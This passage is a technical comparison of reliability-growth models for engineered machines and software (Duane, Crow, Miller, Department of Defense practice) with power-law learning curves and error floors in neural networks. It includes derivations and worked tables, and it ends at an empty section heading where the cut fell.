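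Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, tested how far to trust a fitted floor. The study used 117 published curves of error against resources such as computing power and network size, rather than training data, but with the same formula. Ignatov simulated curves whose floor was exactly zero, with the number and spacing of points typical of the published curves, and fitted a power law with a floor to them. Depending on the shape of the simulated curve, the fit attributed anything from 1 to 98 per cent of the error to a floor that did not exist. Ignatov compares this to a known problem in medical statistics, in which researchers who end a trial too soon cannot distinguish cured patients from those who have not yet relapsed.

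Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent from the text itself. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. In TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, it falls as distance^(−0.88).
2. The sampling noise in a text of n tokens shrinks as n^(−0.5). A link at a given distance stands out from the noise only when the text is long enough, so the distance over which a network can use earlier tokens grows as n^(1/(2 × 0.88)).
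3. The uncertainty about the next token falls as that usable distance^(−0.325).
4. Combining these gives a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185.

The same calculation for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, gives 0.141. Networks trained from scratch on growing portions of the two collections matched both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. But the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has checked the result at the scale of commercial models. The prediction also depends partly on the experiment, because the value of 0.325 came from the losses of networks trained on the most text.

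Both exponents are far below the 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues report. The texts differ, and Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted the loss without subtracting a floor, which would explain some of the gap.

Other learning curves do not fit a single power law, even one with a floor. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a review of more than 50 studies, describes image networks whose performance levels off at both very small and very large amounts of computing, and formulas whose exponent changes at a break point. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats an exponent as a description of one family of models over the measured range, and warns that new data or a new training procedure can change both the slope and the floor.

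### A lower loss does not always mean fewer failures

Duane counted failures, whereas most language-model curves plot loss, which can fall while the number of failures stays the same. For example, if a network raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, its loss on that answer drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but its error count doesn't change because the correct answer was already its first choice.

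Serious failures can also be too rare to affect the loss noticeably. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tokens, giving the correct token a probability of one in a thousand. These mistakes add about 0.0007 nats to the average loss. If the total loss is 2 nats, eliminating all of them would lower it by about 0.03 per cent, too little to see on any of these curves.

Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of two language models shows that loss and failures are only loosely connected. They built Chinchilla to test their formula, training it with the same amount of computation as the older Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text. The first row of the table gives the loss, calculated as the natural logarithm of the published perplexity, and the other rows give the percentage of wrong answers.

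| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Wikipedia text (WikiText), nats | 2.05 | 1.97 | −4% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 25.5% | 22.6% | −11% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 40.0% | 32.4% | −19% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-bench) | 45.6% | 34.9% | −23% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 28.4% | 17.7% | −38% |

A 4 per cent fall in loss accompanied falls of between 11 and 38 per cent in wrong answers. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla's larger training set could have included some of the test text, so the fall in loss may be overstated. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A fall of a fifth in the average error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular kind of failure has become rarer.

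Changing the definition of failure can change the exponent, even for the same networks. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.309 for their image networks when a failure meant that the first guess was wrong, and 0.488 when it meant that the right answer was not among the five best guesses. Ten times as many photographs cut the first failure rate by about half and the second by about two-thirds.

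The link between loss and performance is still weaker in some fields. Sengupta and colleagues cite a study of networks that process graphs (data about objects and the connections between them), in which training loss improved with more data while performance on the intended tasks fluctuated unpredictably.

None of these measures weights errors by the harm they do. Duane's failure count doesn't either, so a leaking seal counts as much as a seized engine. Plotting a curve for serious failures requires defining them and counting them separately.

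### What one point measures

Each point on a neural learning curve is a new network's error on the test set, so it directly estimates that network's current error. It doesn't need a correction like the one that converts Duane's cumulative failure rate to a current rate, and a burst of early failures can't make error appear to fall.

The size of the test set limits how low an error rate a neural learning curve can reliably show. A test on 10,000 photographs measures an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, the same test will produce about five errors, and chance will often make that three or seven. To measure an error rate of one in a million to within about 10 per cent, a researcher would need roughly 100 errors, and therefore 100 million test examples with known answers. Language-model researchers rarely have this problem with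 loss, because every token contributes to the average and the correct answer is simply the next token in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing.

As with hardware, the test must also resemble real use. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their data, so their curves describe performance on data like the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on familiar text. In the formula, a constant penalty acts like a higher c. More training data of the original kind would not remove it.

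### The price of a tenfold improvement

If a failure rate falls as exposure to the power −s, cutting it to a tenth requires multiplying the exposure by a factor k for which k^(−s) = 1/10. The factor is therefore

k = 10^(1/s)

Exposure means test hours, miles or firings for a machine and training examples for a network. Duane's cumulative and current failure rates have the same slope, so the formula applies to both. The hardware slopes in the table come from the Department of Defense's record and from Duane's rule of thumb.

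| What falls | Slope or exponent | Exposure needed for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware failure rate** | | |
| Duane's rule | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Missiles, average | 0.46 | 150 times |
| Systems measured by time or distance, average | 0.34 | 870 times |
| Systems measured by time or distance, lowest | 0.23 | 22,000 times |
| **Neural error rate** (Hestness and colleagues) | | |
| Images, right answer not in the best five guesses | 0.488 | 110 times |
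| Images, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 65 million times |
| **Neural loss, no floor subtracted** | | |
| Text, by token (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | 34 billion times |
| Text, by word (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | 1.4 × 10^15 times |
| **Neural loss above a fitted floor** | | |
| Text, small networks (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.5 | 100 times |
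| Text, refitted (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.366 | 540 times |

The factor by which training data must grow to cut error tenfold is very sensitive to the exponent when the exponent is small. It is ten billion at an exponent of 0.1 and 100,000 at 0.2. Mismeasuring the exponent by a few hundredths hardly matters for Duane's machines, but it can change the amount of data needed to improve a translation system by a factor of a thousand.

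Image and speech networks improve with data about as fast as the slower hardware programmes improve with testing, but translation networks improve much more slowly. This compares only proportional changes, because a labelled photograph usually costs far less than an hour on an engine test stand. NIST's machine had run for 1,500 hours. At Duane's slope of 0.5, it would need to reach 150,000 hours to improve tenfold, which is 17 years of continuous running for a single machine. It may be easier to get 1,700 times as many photographs for a network, if people can label them.

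The largest factors in the table are not realistic data requirements, because the formula would stop working long before loss fell tenfold. At an exponent of 0.095, Kaplan and colleagues would have had to increase their 23 billion tokens to about 8 × 10^20 to achieve that reduction. The resulting loss of 0.2 nats would be far below either estimate of the floor for English text.

The last two rows avoid that problem, but total loss improves much less than the loss above the floor. For example, cutting the loss above the floor to a tenth, from 0.5 nats to 0.05, lowers the total loss by only about a fifth, from 2.32 nats to 1.87.

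### Targets below the floor

With a floor, the number of examples needed to reach a target error is

n = (a / (target − c))^(1/b)

As the target approaches c, the bracket grows without limit, and for a target at or below c the equation has no solution. The next example again uses the invented network that gets 5 per cent of test photographs wrong after training on 100,000 examples, with an exponent of 0.3, first with no floor and then with a floor of 1 per cent.

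| Target error | Examples needed, no floor | Examples needed, floor of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 million | 2.6 million |
| 1.5% | 5.5 million | 100 million |
| 1.1% | 16 million | 22 billion |
| 1.0% | 21 million | unreachable |
| 0.5% | 215 million | unreachable |

At 100,000 examples the two versions have the same error, and their visible slopes are 0.30 and 0.24. Ignatov's simulations suggest that a researcher with a few noisy points could easily mistake one for the other. The amounts of training data they need differ by less than threefold for a target error of 2.5 per cent, but by more than a thousandfold for 1.1 per cent.

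Even a tiny error floor can put very low failure rates out of reach. A floor of one error in a million would be invisible on every curve that Hestness and colleagues measured, but no amount of the same kind of data could then reduce the error rate to one in a billion.

Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing the network with people who have only the same information. If people make fewer errors, the network has not reached the error floor, and a better network or more data might still help. If the network is at the floor, lowering the error may require data with more information about each case. For a photograph too blurred to identify, this would mean taking a sharper one rather than collecting more blurred ones.

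## Why many rare failure modes can produce both curves

A machine's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its failure modes, and a mode drops out of the sum once a failure reveals it and engineers fix it. If there are many modes and their rates differ widely enough, the sum falls along Duane's line, although no single mode follows a power law. The same mathematics applies to a neural network that has to learn many separate things, some common and some rare.

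### From one failure mode to a power law

Suppose that a failure mode with rate r causes failures at random, that engineers remove it completely the first time it appears, and that removing it does not affect the other modes. Real fixes often remove only part of a mode's rate, but this simple case shows where the line comes from.

1. The probability that the mode has not yet appeared after t hours is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.
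2. A mode that has not appeared still adds r to the failure rate, and a mode that engineers have removed adds nothing. The mode's expected contribution is therefore r · e^(−rt).
3. Adding up all the modes gives the machine's expected failure rate, Σ r · e^(−rt).
4. Suppose that the number of modes with rates near r is proportional to r^(−1−β), with β between 0 and 1, so that rare modes greatly outnumber frequent ones. The sum then becomes an integral of r^(−β) · e^(−rt) over all rates.
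5. Substituting x = rt moves every t outside the integral:

expected failure rate ∝ t^(β−1) · ∫ x^(−β) · e^(−x) dx

The remaining integral is a fixed number, so the failure rate is proportional to t^(β−1). This is Crow's formula, with a growth slope of 1 − β.

The same assumption can be expressed as a ranking. If the number of modes with rates above r is proportional to r^(−β), the k-th most frequent mode has a rate proportional to k^(−1/β). A growth slope of 0.5 requires rates that fall as 1/k².

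### A list that ends

Suppose the k-th mode causes 1/k² failures an hour. The first mode causes a failure about once an hour, the tenth once in 100 hours and the hundredth once in 10,000 hours. With infinitely many modes, the expected failure rate after the first few hours is very close to 0.886/√t, where 0.886 is half the square root of π. The table compares this machine with one that has only the first 100 modes.

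| Test hours | Failures per hour, endless list | Failures per hour, 100 modes | Slope since the previous row, 100 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0014 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0028 | 0.00000002 | 4.8 |

The second machine's line bends down as its list of failure modes runs out. After 10,000 hours even the rarest mode has probably appeared, and the failure rate then drops sharply. An engineer who stopped at 1,000 hours would have about 46 failures to plot and would hardly notice the bend.

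Crow's curve is impossible at its start because a density proportional to r^(−1−β) includes modes with arbitrarily high rates, which together make the initial failure rate infinite. A real machine has a most frequent mode, so its initial failure rate is finite. In the example, all the modes together fail about 1.6 times an hour at the start, and the curve begins flat.

### Miller's models

Miller (1985) worked out this derivation for software bugs in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, with a journal version in 1986. He showed that several well-known reliability models differ only in what they assume about the rates at which individual bugs cause failures. If all the bugs have the same rate, the overall failure rate falls exponentially, and if the rates follow a power law, the result is the Duane and Crow model.

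The evidence on actual bug rates was mixed. R. W. Phillips of IBM had found that the number of design errors at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate, as the derivation requires. But Nagel, who debugged the same programs from scratch up to 50 times to measure the rate of each bug, found that the rates were roughly geometric, with each a fixed fraction of the next-highest rate. Miller calculated that geometric rates make the failure rate fall as 1/t, a slope of 1. The slopes near 1 that Jones attributed to a burst of early failures could therefore also come from a machine that was steadily improving.

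Both sets of measurements come from software. Mechanical failure modes may be distributed differently, and engineers can't check by returning a prototype to its original state 50 times.

Miller's assumptions can also be wrong. At a NASA laboratory, G. E. Migneault found that a program with two bugs could fail more often than the rates of the separate bugs would suggest, so bugs are not always independent. If a program's inputs change systematically over time, its bugs may not appear at random.

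Miller proved that under this mechanism the expected failure rate must fall throughout the test, and that the fall must keep slowing when plotted on linear axes. If a machine's expected failure rate rises, or falls slowly at first and then faster, its engineers are not just finding and fixing a fixed set of failure modes. They may have introduced new faults, or the test conditions may have changed.

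Unrecorded testing also changes the shape of the curve. If a machine ran for 500 hours before logging began, its failure rate is proportional to (t + 500)^(β−1), where t is the logged time. On a log-log plot, this curve is almost flat at first and steepens later, even though the machine was improving all along.

### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Engineers seldom know how the rates of their failure modes are distributed, but they can still limit the total. In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, considered a single mode's expected contribution, r · e^(−rt), and asked which r makes it largest. A frequent mode has almost certainly been found by time t, and a very rare one contributes little even if it remains. The worst case lies between them, at r = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e · t). A machine that started with N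 modes therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N / (e · t)

For the machine with 100 modes, the upper limit after 10,000 hours is 0.0037 failures an hour, and the actual rate is 0.0014. The two would be equal only if every mode had a rate of exactly 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times the actual rate.

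The limit falls with a slope of 1, steeper than almost any measured growth slope. A line with a slope below 1 must eventually cross it, so if engineers fix each failure mode when it appears, Duane's line cannot continue forever in a machine with a finite number of modes. The machine with eight failures in 1,500 hours has a slope of 0.437. If it started with 100 modes, its line would cross the limit after about 63,000 hours and would have to bend down before then. Reaching a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 10^18 hours, and the machine would have to start with at least 2.7 billion modes to stay on the line that long.

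That estimate of 10^18 hours is therefore probably much too pessimistic for a machine whose failure modes all get complete fixes. But the limit is little help in practice. With 100 modes, it guarantees a rate of at most one failure per billion hours only after 37 billion hours of testing, or about four million years.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several records of software failures. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which contained 31 faults in all, most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum average. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault. In telephone exchanges, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. However, the comparisons were not true predictions, because they used the number of faults already found, in most cases with 50 per cent added for undiscovered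 ones. An engineer would need to know the number of faults in advance.

### The same sum for a learner

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that only memorises. It recalls the correct answer for every item it has seen and fails on every item it has not. If an item turns up with probability p, the chance that it is missing from n training examples is (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is

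Σ p · (1 − p)^n

For small p, (1 − p)^n is nearly e^(−pn), so the sum has nearly the same form as the one for the machine, with items in place of failure modes and training examples in place of test hours. Hutter points out that statisticians had already used the same expression to estimate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species.

Suppose the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is an exponent above zero and not the height constant in the formula for test error. Hutter showed that the error is then proportional to

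n^(−a/(1+a))

When the frequencies fall as 1/k², a is 1, the data exponent is 0.5, and Hutter's constant is 0.886, the same as for the machine. As with the machine's cumulative and current failure rates, the error averaged over the whole training history is 1/(1 − b) times the current error.

A finite list of failure modes also makes the learning curve bend down. Hutter tested the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The power law fitted fairly well, but with more examples the error fell faster than the fitted line because the book has a finite vocabulary.

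Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. Unlike a neural network, it cannot generalise from one item to another.

### Skills in place of items

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorised items with skills, such as continuing a numbered list or doing arithmetic. They called these skills quanta, and assumed that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently needed skills first. They also assumed that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The data exponent then follows in four steps:

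1. A network learns a skill once its training set contains some threshold number of examples that use it, τ.
2. With n examples, the k-th skill appears about n · k^(−(1+a)) times, ignoring a constant. The network therefore learns skills up to rank K, where K is proportional to (n/τ)^(1/(1+a)).
3. The error above the floor comes from the skills beyond K. The sum of their frequencies is proportional to K^(−a).
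4. Substituting K gives an error above the floor proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

For a machine, the k-th failure mode had a rate proportional to k^(−1/β). Setting 1/β equal to 1 + a gives β = 1/(1+a), and the growth slope becomes

1 − β = a/(1+a)

This is the data exponent, so failure modes and skills with the same distribution of frequencies give lines of the same steepness.

The two derivations give the same slope even though one failure is enough to reveal a fault and a network may need thousands of examples to learn a skill. This is because the substitution x = rt works for any rule in which the chance that a mode remains depends only on r multiplied by t. The rule affects only the constant left in the integral, as long as that constant is finite. Needing a hundred times as many examples per skill therefore raises the line without changing its slope. The slope depends on how common the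 modes are, not on how hard each one is to fix or learn.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) reached the same data exponent by a different method, solving the training equations of a simplified model that learns a set of separate skills. After they fitted one constant to the first skill, the model also predicted when a small neural network would acquire the next four.

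### How much of the error is rare

Conversely, a slope s implies that the rate of the k-th most frequent mode falls as k^(−1/(1−s)). If this power law holds for every rank, one can calculate how much of the initial failure rate comes from modes outside the 100 most frequent.

| Curve | Slope or exponent | Power of rank at which rates fall | Share of initial rate outside the top 100 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
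| Duane's rule | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6% |
| Machines measured by time or distance, average | 0.34 | 1.52 | 7% |
| Images, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 1.45 | 10% |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 1.15 | 47% |
| Text, loss by word, no floor subtracted | 0.066 | 1.07 | 69% |
| Text, loss above a fitted floor | 0.366 | 1.58 | 5% |

On this account, shallow curves come from problems in which much of the error lies in rare cases. Language is a plausible example. A word's frequency in ordinary text is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. If the frequencies followed 1/k exactly, the slope would be zero. Miller found that software likewise shows no reliability growth when its bug rates follow Zipf's law.

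These figures are unreliable for text. The last two rows both describe language models, but subtracting a floor reduces the share of rare cases from 69 per cent to 5 per cent. Any distribution of rare skills inferred from a learning curve therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of the curve's floor.

### Do networks learn this way?

Michaud and colleagues tested their account on an artificial problem built to satisfy it. Each of 500 subtasks required the network to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The predicted data exponent was 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, and the measured error fell at roughly that rate as the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The network typically learned each subtask abruptly, the common ones before the rare ones, while the average error over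 all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real network, but the researchers had put the power law into the data.

To find the skills involved in predicting language, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those that would have changed the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. For groups ranked between 100 and 1,000, group size was proportional to rank to the power −1.24. The theory predicted an exponent of −1.08, based on how loss fell with model size across a family of models.

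The researchers put the uncertainty of the measured power at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. The test is weak, however, because powers between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to data exponents between 0.04 and 0.31, a range that includes most of the exponents measured for language models without subtracting a floor.

Another of the theory's predictions matches the measurements less well. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss should fall with an exponent of a for network size and a/(1+a) for data, which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, so the data exponent was larger. Both exponents come from fits without a loss floor, and larger networks also learn more from the same data, which the theory leaves out. The mismatch counts against the simple version of the theory more than against the general idea that rare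 skills shape the curve.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. On most tokens, the loss improved at several network sizes instead of dropping once. Either each token depends on many skills, or learning is gradual and there are no separate skills. The few sudden drops could also have been noise, because the researchers had only one model of each size.

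### A power law without any learning

A mixture of exponentials can give a power law even when nothing improves. Researchers had noticed that when a language model makes many attempts at each problem in a set, the share of problems with no successful attempt falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. This was puzzling because the chance of failing all k attempts at one problem is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and this falls exponentially with k.

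Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, using 128 mathematics problems and seven models of different sizes. They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with very small p is proportional to p^(b−1). Problems that a model can solve, but very rarely does, keep the average from falling exponentially. If a set has too few of them, the average falls faster than any power law.

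The machine satisfies the same condition. Modes with rates near r contribute a failure rate proportional to r · r^(−1−β) = r^(−β), which equals r^(b−1) because the slope b is 1 − β.

Schaeffer and colleagues have stronger evidence for their mechanism than anyone has for machines or for training, because they could measure p for each problem and check both parts of the explanation. In simulations, estimating the exponent from the distribution of p took roughly a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to fit the curve. But the model does not change between attempts, so a straight line on a log-log plot is not evidence that a system is learning.

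### Smooth learning gives the same line

Some researchers explain neural learning curves without assuming that networks learn separate skills. If each example in a data set consists of many measurements, the covariance matrix records how those measurements vary together. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction of variation uncorrelated with the others, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation along it. In images, overall brightness might be one direction with a large eigenvalue, and fine texture might be spread over many directions with small eigenvalues.

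Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argues that the eigenvalues of natural data such as text and images fall as a power law, and that a network learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. On this view, the data determine the exponent, and the network's design mainly affects the height of the line. This would fit the finding by Hestness and colleagues that design changes moved their curves without changing the slope, but the theory of skills would fit it too, because it also attributes the slope to the data.

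The mathematics is almost the same as before. In a linear model, a much simpler learner than a neural network, the error along a direction with eigenvalue v shrinks in proportion to e^(−2vt) as training time t increases. If the correct answer depends equally on every direction, the total error is proportional to

Σ v · e^(−2vt)

This is the same sum as for the machine, except for a factor of 2 that does not affect the slope, but the exponential has a different meaning. For a machine, each fault is either present or gone, and e^(−rt) is the probability that it is still present. In the linear model, every direction improves a little at each step, and e^(−2vt) is the fraction of an error that remains. The average curve alone does not show which process produced it.

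Other explanations do not require rare failure modes. Suppose a learner approximates a smooth function of d variables by dividing the input space into m equal cells and storing one value for each. The width of a cell is proportional to m^(−1/d), and so is the error. With ten variables the exponent is 0.1, which is close to the values for language models. According to Michaud and colleagues, Sharma and Kaplan used this kind of argument to explain how error falls with network size, and Bahri and colleagues extended it to the amount of data. In this argument, the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in the data.

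### Choosing between mechanisms

Even engineers who accept this explanation can't learn much about the list of failure modes from one test. Miller proved that a single failure record can't be used to distinguish some models with a fixed number of bugs from others with a random number. He also found that a model with finitely many bugs and one with infinitely many can produce nearly the same data over a limited test. Engineers may therefore be unable to tell from the record whether the failure modes are about to run out, and so whether the line will bend down.

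The rates need not follow a power law either. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite earlier research in which the logarithms of fault rates followed a bell curve. They propose that a program's structure naturally produces this pattern. A wide bell curve gives a line that bends gradually, and the bend could easily go unnoticed in a short test.

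If the rates do follow a power law, that also needs an explanation. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers one by treating a network's learning as crossing a series of barriers. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, and barriers become exponentially rarer with height, the waiting times follow a power law. This would explain why power laws are so common, but it replaces an assumption about frequencies with one about barriers, which are harder to measure.

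For neural networks, Viering and Loog concluded in 2021 that a power law was no more than "a good candidate" for the learning curve, because the researchers who reported one had not statistically tested it against other formulas. Even a better fit would not identify the mechanism. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents learn from real-world environments, several S-shaped curves fitted the scores almost equally well, and the researchers chose one because its formula matched their idea of how the agents improve. In an experiment, agents that carried over what they had learned did better than agents given the same budget for independent attempts, so repeated luck could not explain all of the improvement.

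Experiments of this kind are more informative than longer curves. For software, an engineer can debug the same program many times and measure each bug's rate, as Nagel did. For a network, a researcher can record which test examples it gets wrong at each training set size, and see whether whole groups of errors disappear together, in order of frequency, or every group shrinks gradually. For a machine, engineers can count how often each failure mode appears in their log, though if they fix every mode on sight, each will appear only once.

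Few researchers have connected the two fields directly. Novikov's comparison of natural and artificial learning systems comes close because it traces one formula through both debugging and neural network theory. *Attention's Gravitational Field* (Zhang, 2026) cites Duane's model to explain why words in a sentence influence each other less as the distance between them grows. Zhang treats a longer phrase as a response to a shorter one's failure to express what the speaker meant. This analogy is loose and unrelated to how a network's error falls with more data.

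## What one fix removes in a machine and in a network

The calculation that derives Duane's line from many rare failure modes assumes that engineers remove each mode completely when it first appears and break nothing else. In practice, engineers leave some modes unfixed, and their fixes usually remove only part of a mode's failure rate. Both shortfalls limit how far testing can improve a machine. Retraining a network to correct its errors has a different weakness, since it can break answers the network used to get right.

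### What a fix leaves behind

The Department of Defense sorts failure modes by whether engineers plan to fix them. Engineers will fix correctable modes (B-modes in its handbook) if they appear in testing, but will leave accepted modes (A-modes) as they are. Management strategy (MS) is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from correctable modes.

MS is a share of the failure rate, though according to the handbook people often mistake it for the share of modes or failures that engineers correct. Suppose a machine has one correctable mode that fails once in ten hours and ten accepted modes that each fail once in 1,000 hours. The engineers will fix only one of the eleven modes, but MS is 0.1/0.11, or 0.91. For the newly developed parts of a system, the department considers an MS of at least 0.90 necessary in most programmes and considers it imprudent to plan on more than 0.96.

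The fix effectiveness factor is the fraction of a failure mode's rate that a fix removes. At a factor of 0.70, a mode that failed once in 100 hours will fail once in 333 hours after the fix. The Army's historical averages for individual systems range from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70, though software fixes may do better. A fix can look better in testing than in service. Engineers sometimes install an interim fix to keep a test going, and the production version then needs its own test.

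With these two numbers an engineer can calculate the growth potential, the best MTBF the machine could reach if every correctable mode appeared and got a fix. Accepted modes keep their share of the initial failure rate, 1 − MS. Correctable modes keep MS · (1 − d), where d is the mean fix effectiveness. The two remainders add up to 1 − MS · d, so

growth potential = initial MTBF / (1 − MS · d)

| MS | Mean fix effectiveness, d | Growth potential, as a multiple of the initial MTBF |
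|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 5.2 |
| 0.96 | 0.85 | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 20 |

At an MS of 0.95 and average fix effectiveness, about a third of the initial failure rate remains permanently. Failure modes left unfixed account for 5% of the initial rate and incomplete fixes account for 28.5%, so making fixes more effective raises the MTBF ceiling much more than fixing more modes. Fixing every mode with the same effectiveness would raise the ceiling only from 3.0 to 3.3 times the initial MTBF.

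Engineers can pass this ceiling by fixing the same mode again. If a second fix removes 70 per cent of the failure rate left by the first, the ceiling rises to 7.4 times the initial MTBF. But after the first fix, the mode takes more than three times as long to reappear, so the second round needs a much longer test.

### How far programmes have had to grow

In the Department of Defense's historical record, initial MTBF averaged 0.30 of the target MTBF, with a median of 0.27 and a range of 0.15 to 0.47. The average programme therefore had to improve its system's MTBF by a factor of about 3.3, slightly more than the growth potential that average fixes allow. The averages for growth and for fixes may not describe the same programmes, and those with the most growth may have had the most effective fixes. But a ratio of 0.15 requires a 6.7-fold improvement, which even the most effective fixes on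 record could not achieve in one round.

The department advises planners to set the goal at 60 to 80 per cent of the growth potential, because the last correctable modes are rare and testing would take too long to find them. It says that staying within the upper limit requires an initial MTBF of at least 0.30 of the goal. That figure assumes an MS of 0.95 and a mean fix effectiveness of 0.80, which is unusually high. At the historical average effectiveness of 0.70, the initial MTBF would have to be 0.42 of the goal.

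The handbook's own planning example breaks the rule. In it, a system grows from 25 to 90 hours between failures, with a management strategy (MS) of 0.95 and an effectiveness of 0.80. These values give a growth potential of 104 hours, so the 90-hour goal is 86 per cent of the growth potential.

Testing alone cannot make up for low initial reliability. The department blames low initial MTBFs for the "unacceptably high percentage" of its systems that missed their reliability thresholds in operational trials, and it recommends more design work before the main growth test begins.

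### Sixteen fixes in a simulated test

Even when engineers fix everything they have found, the machine stays below its growth potential, because some correctable failure modes have not appeared yet. The Department of Defense illustrates the gap with a simulated 400-hour test in which engineers make no fixes until the end. The machine fails 42 times, with 10 failures from accepted modes and 32 from 16 correctable modes. Engineers then estimate the effectiveness of each of the 16 fixes, with values from 0.46 to 0.92.

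The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the fixes, the failure rate is 42/400, or 0.105 an hour, which is an MTBF of 9.5 hours.
2. Multiplying each correctable mode's failures by the fraction its fix would leave, and adding up the results, gives 7.82 failures. With the ten from accepted modes, the rate is 17.82/400, or 0.0446 an hour. The MTBF is 22.45 hours.
3. To allow for modes still to be found, Crow fitted his power law to the times at which each of the 16 modes first appeared. The fitted exponent, β, is 0.797, so at the end of the test new modes are appearing at a rate of 0.797 × 16/400, or 0.032 an hour.
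4. Multiplying this rate by the mean effectiveness, 0.72, gives 0.023 an hour. Adding it to the result of the second step gives a projected rate of 0.0675 an hour and an MTBF of 14.8 hours.

The second step estimates the growth potential, although defence programmes widely used its result as the MTBF after the 16 fixes. Six of the 16 modes failed only once. A mode that fails once in 4,000 hours on average, but happens to fail during a 400-hour test, looks ten times as frequent as it is. Modes that did not fail during the test appear to have a failure rate of zero. On average the two errors cancel, so the 32 failures are a fair measure of all the correctable modes together, found and unfound. Reducing all 32 by the fix effectiveness therefore treats the unfound modes as if they had been fixed too, and the last step corrects for this.

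The older method overstated the MTBF by half in this example. The National Research Council reports a similar problem with two schemes that discounted past missile failures after a fix. In simulations, the schemes made reliability look much better than it was, especially when the real improvement was modest.

The projection is uncertain because three of the 16 modes first appeared in the last 21 hours, which raised the fitted rate of new modes. A simpler way to estimate the total rate of the modes not yet seen is to divide the number of modes seen exactly once by the test time. This works because a mode with rate r has probability rT · e^(−rT) of appearing exactly once in T hours. Dividing by T gives r · e^(−rT), which is the mode's rate times the probability that it has not appeared. Here the estimate is 6/400, or 0.015 an hour, which is less than half of Crow's figure and would put the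 projected MTBF at 18 hours. This estimate is also rough, because it is based on only six modes.

The effectiveness factors add more uncertainty because engineers often have to estimate them before any retest. If all 16 fixes had the lowest historical effectiveness, 0.55, the growth potential would be 16.4 hours and the projection 12.7 hours. At 0.85, they would be 27.0 and 15.6 hours. The projection changes less because it depends heavily on unfixed modes.

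More testing closes the gap slowly. If new failure modes kept following the fitted curve, halving the rate at which they appear would take about 30 times as much testing, or 12,000 hours.

### A ceiling on a line that has none

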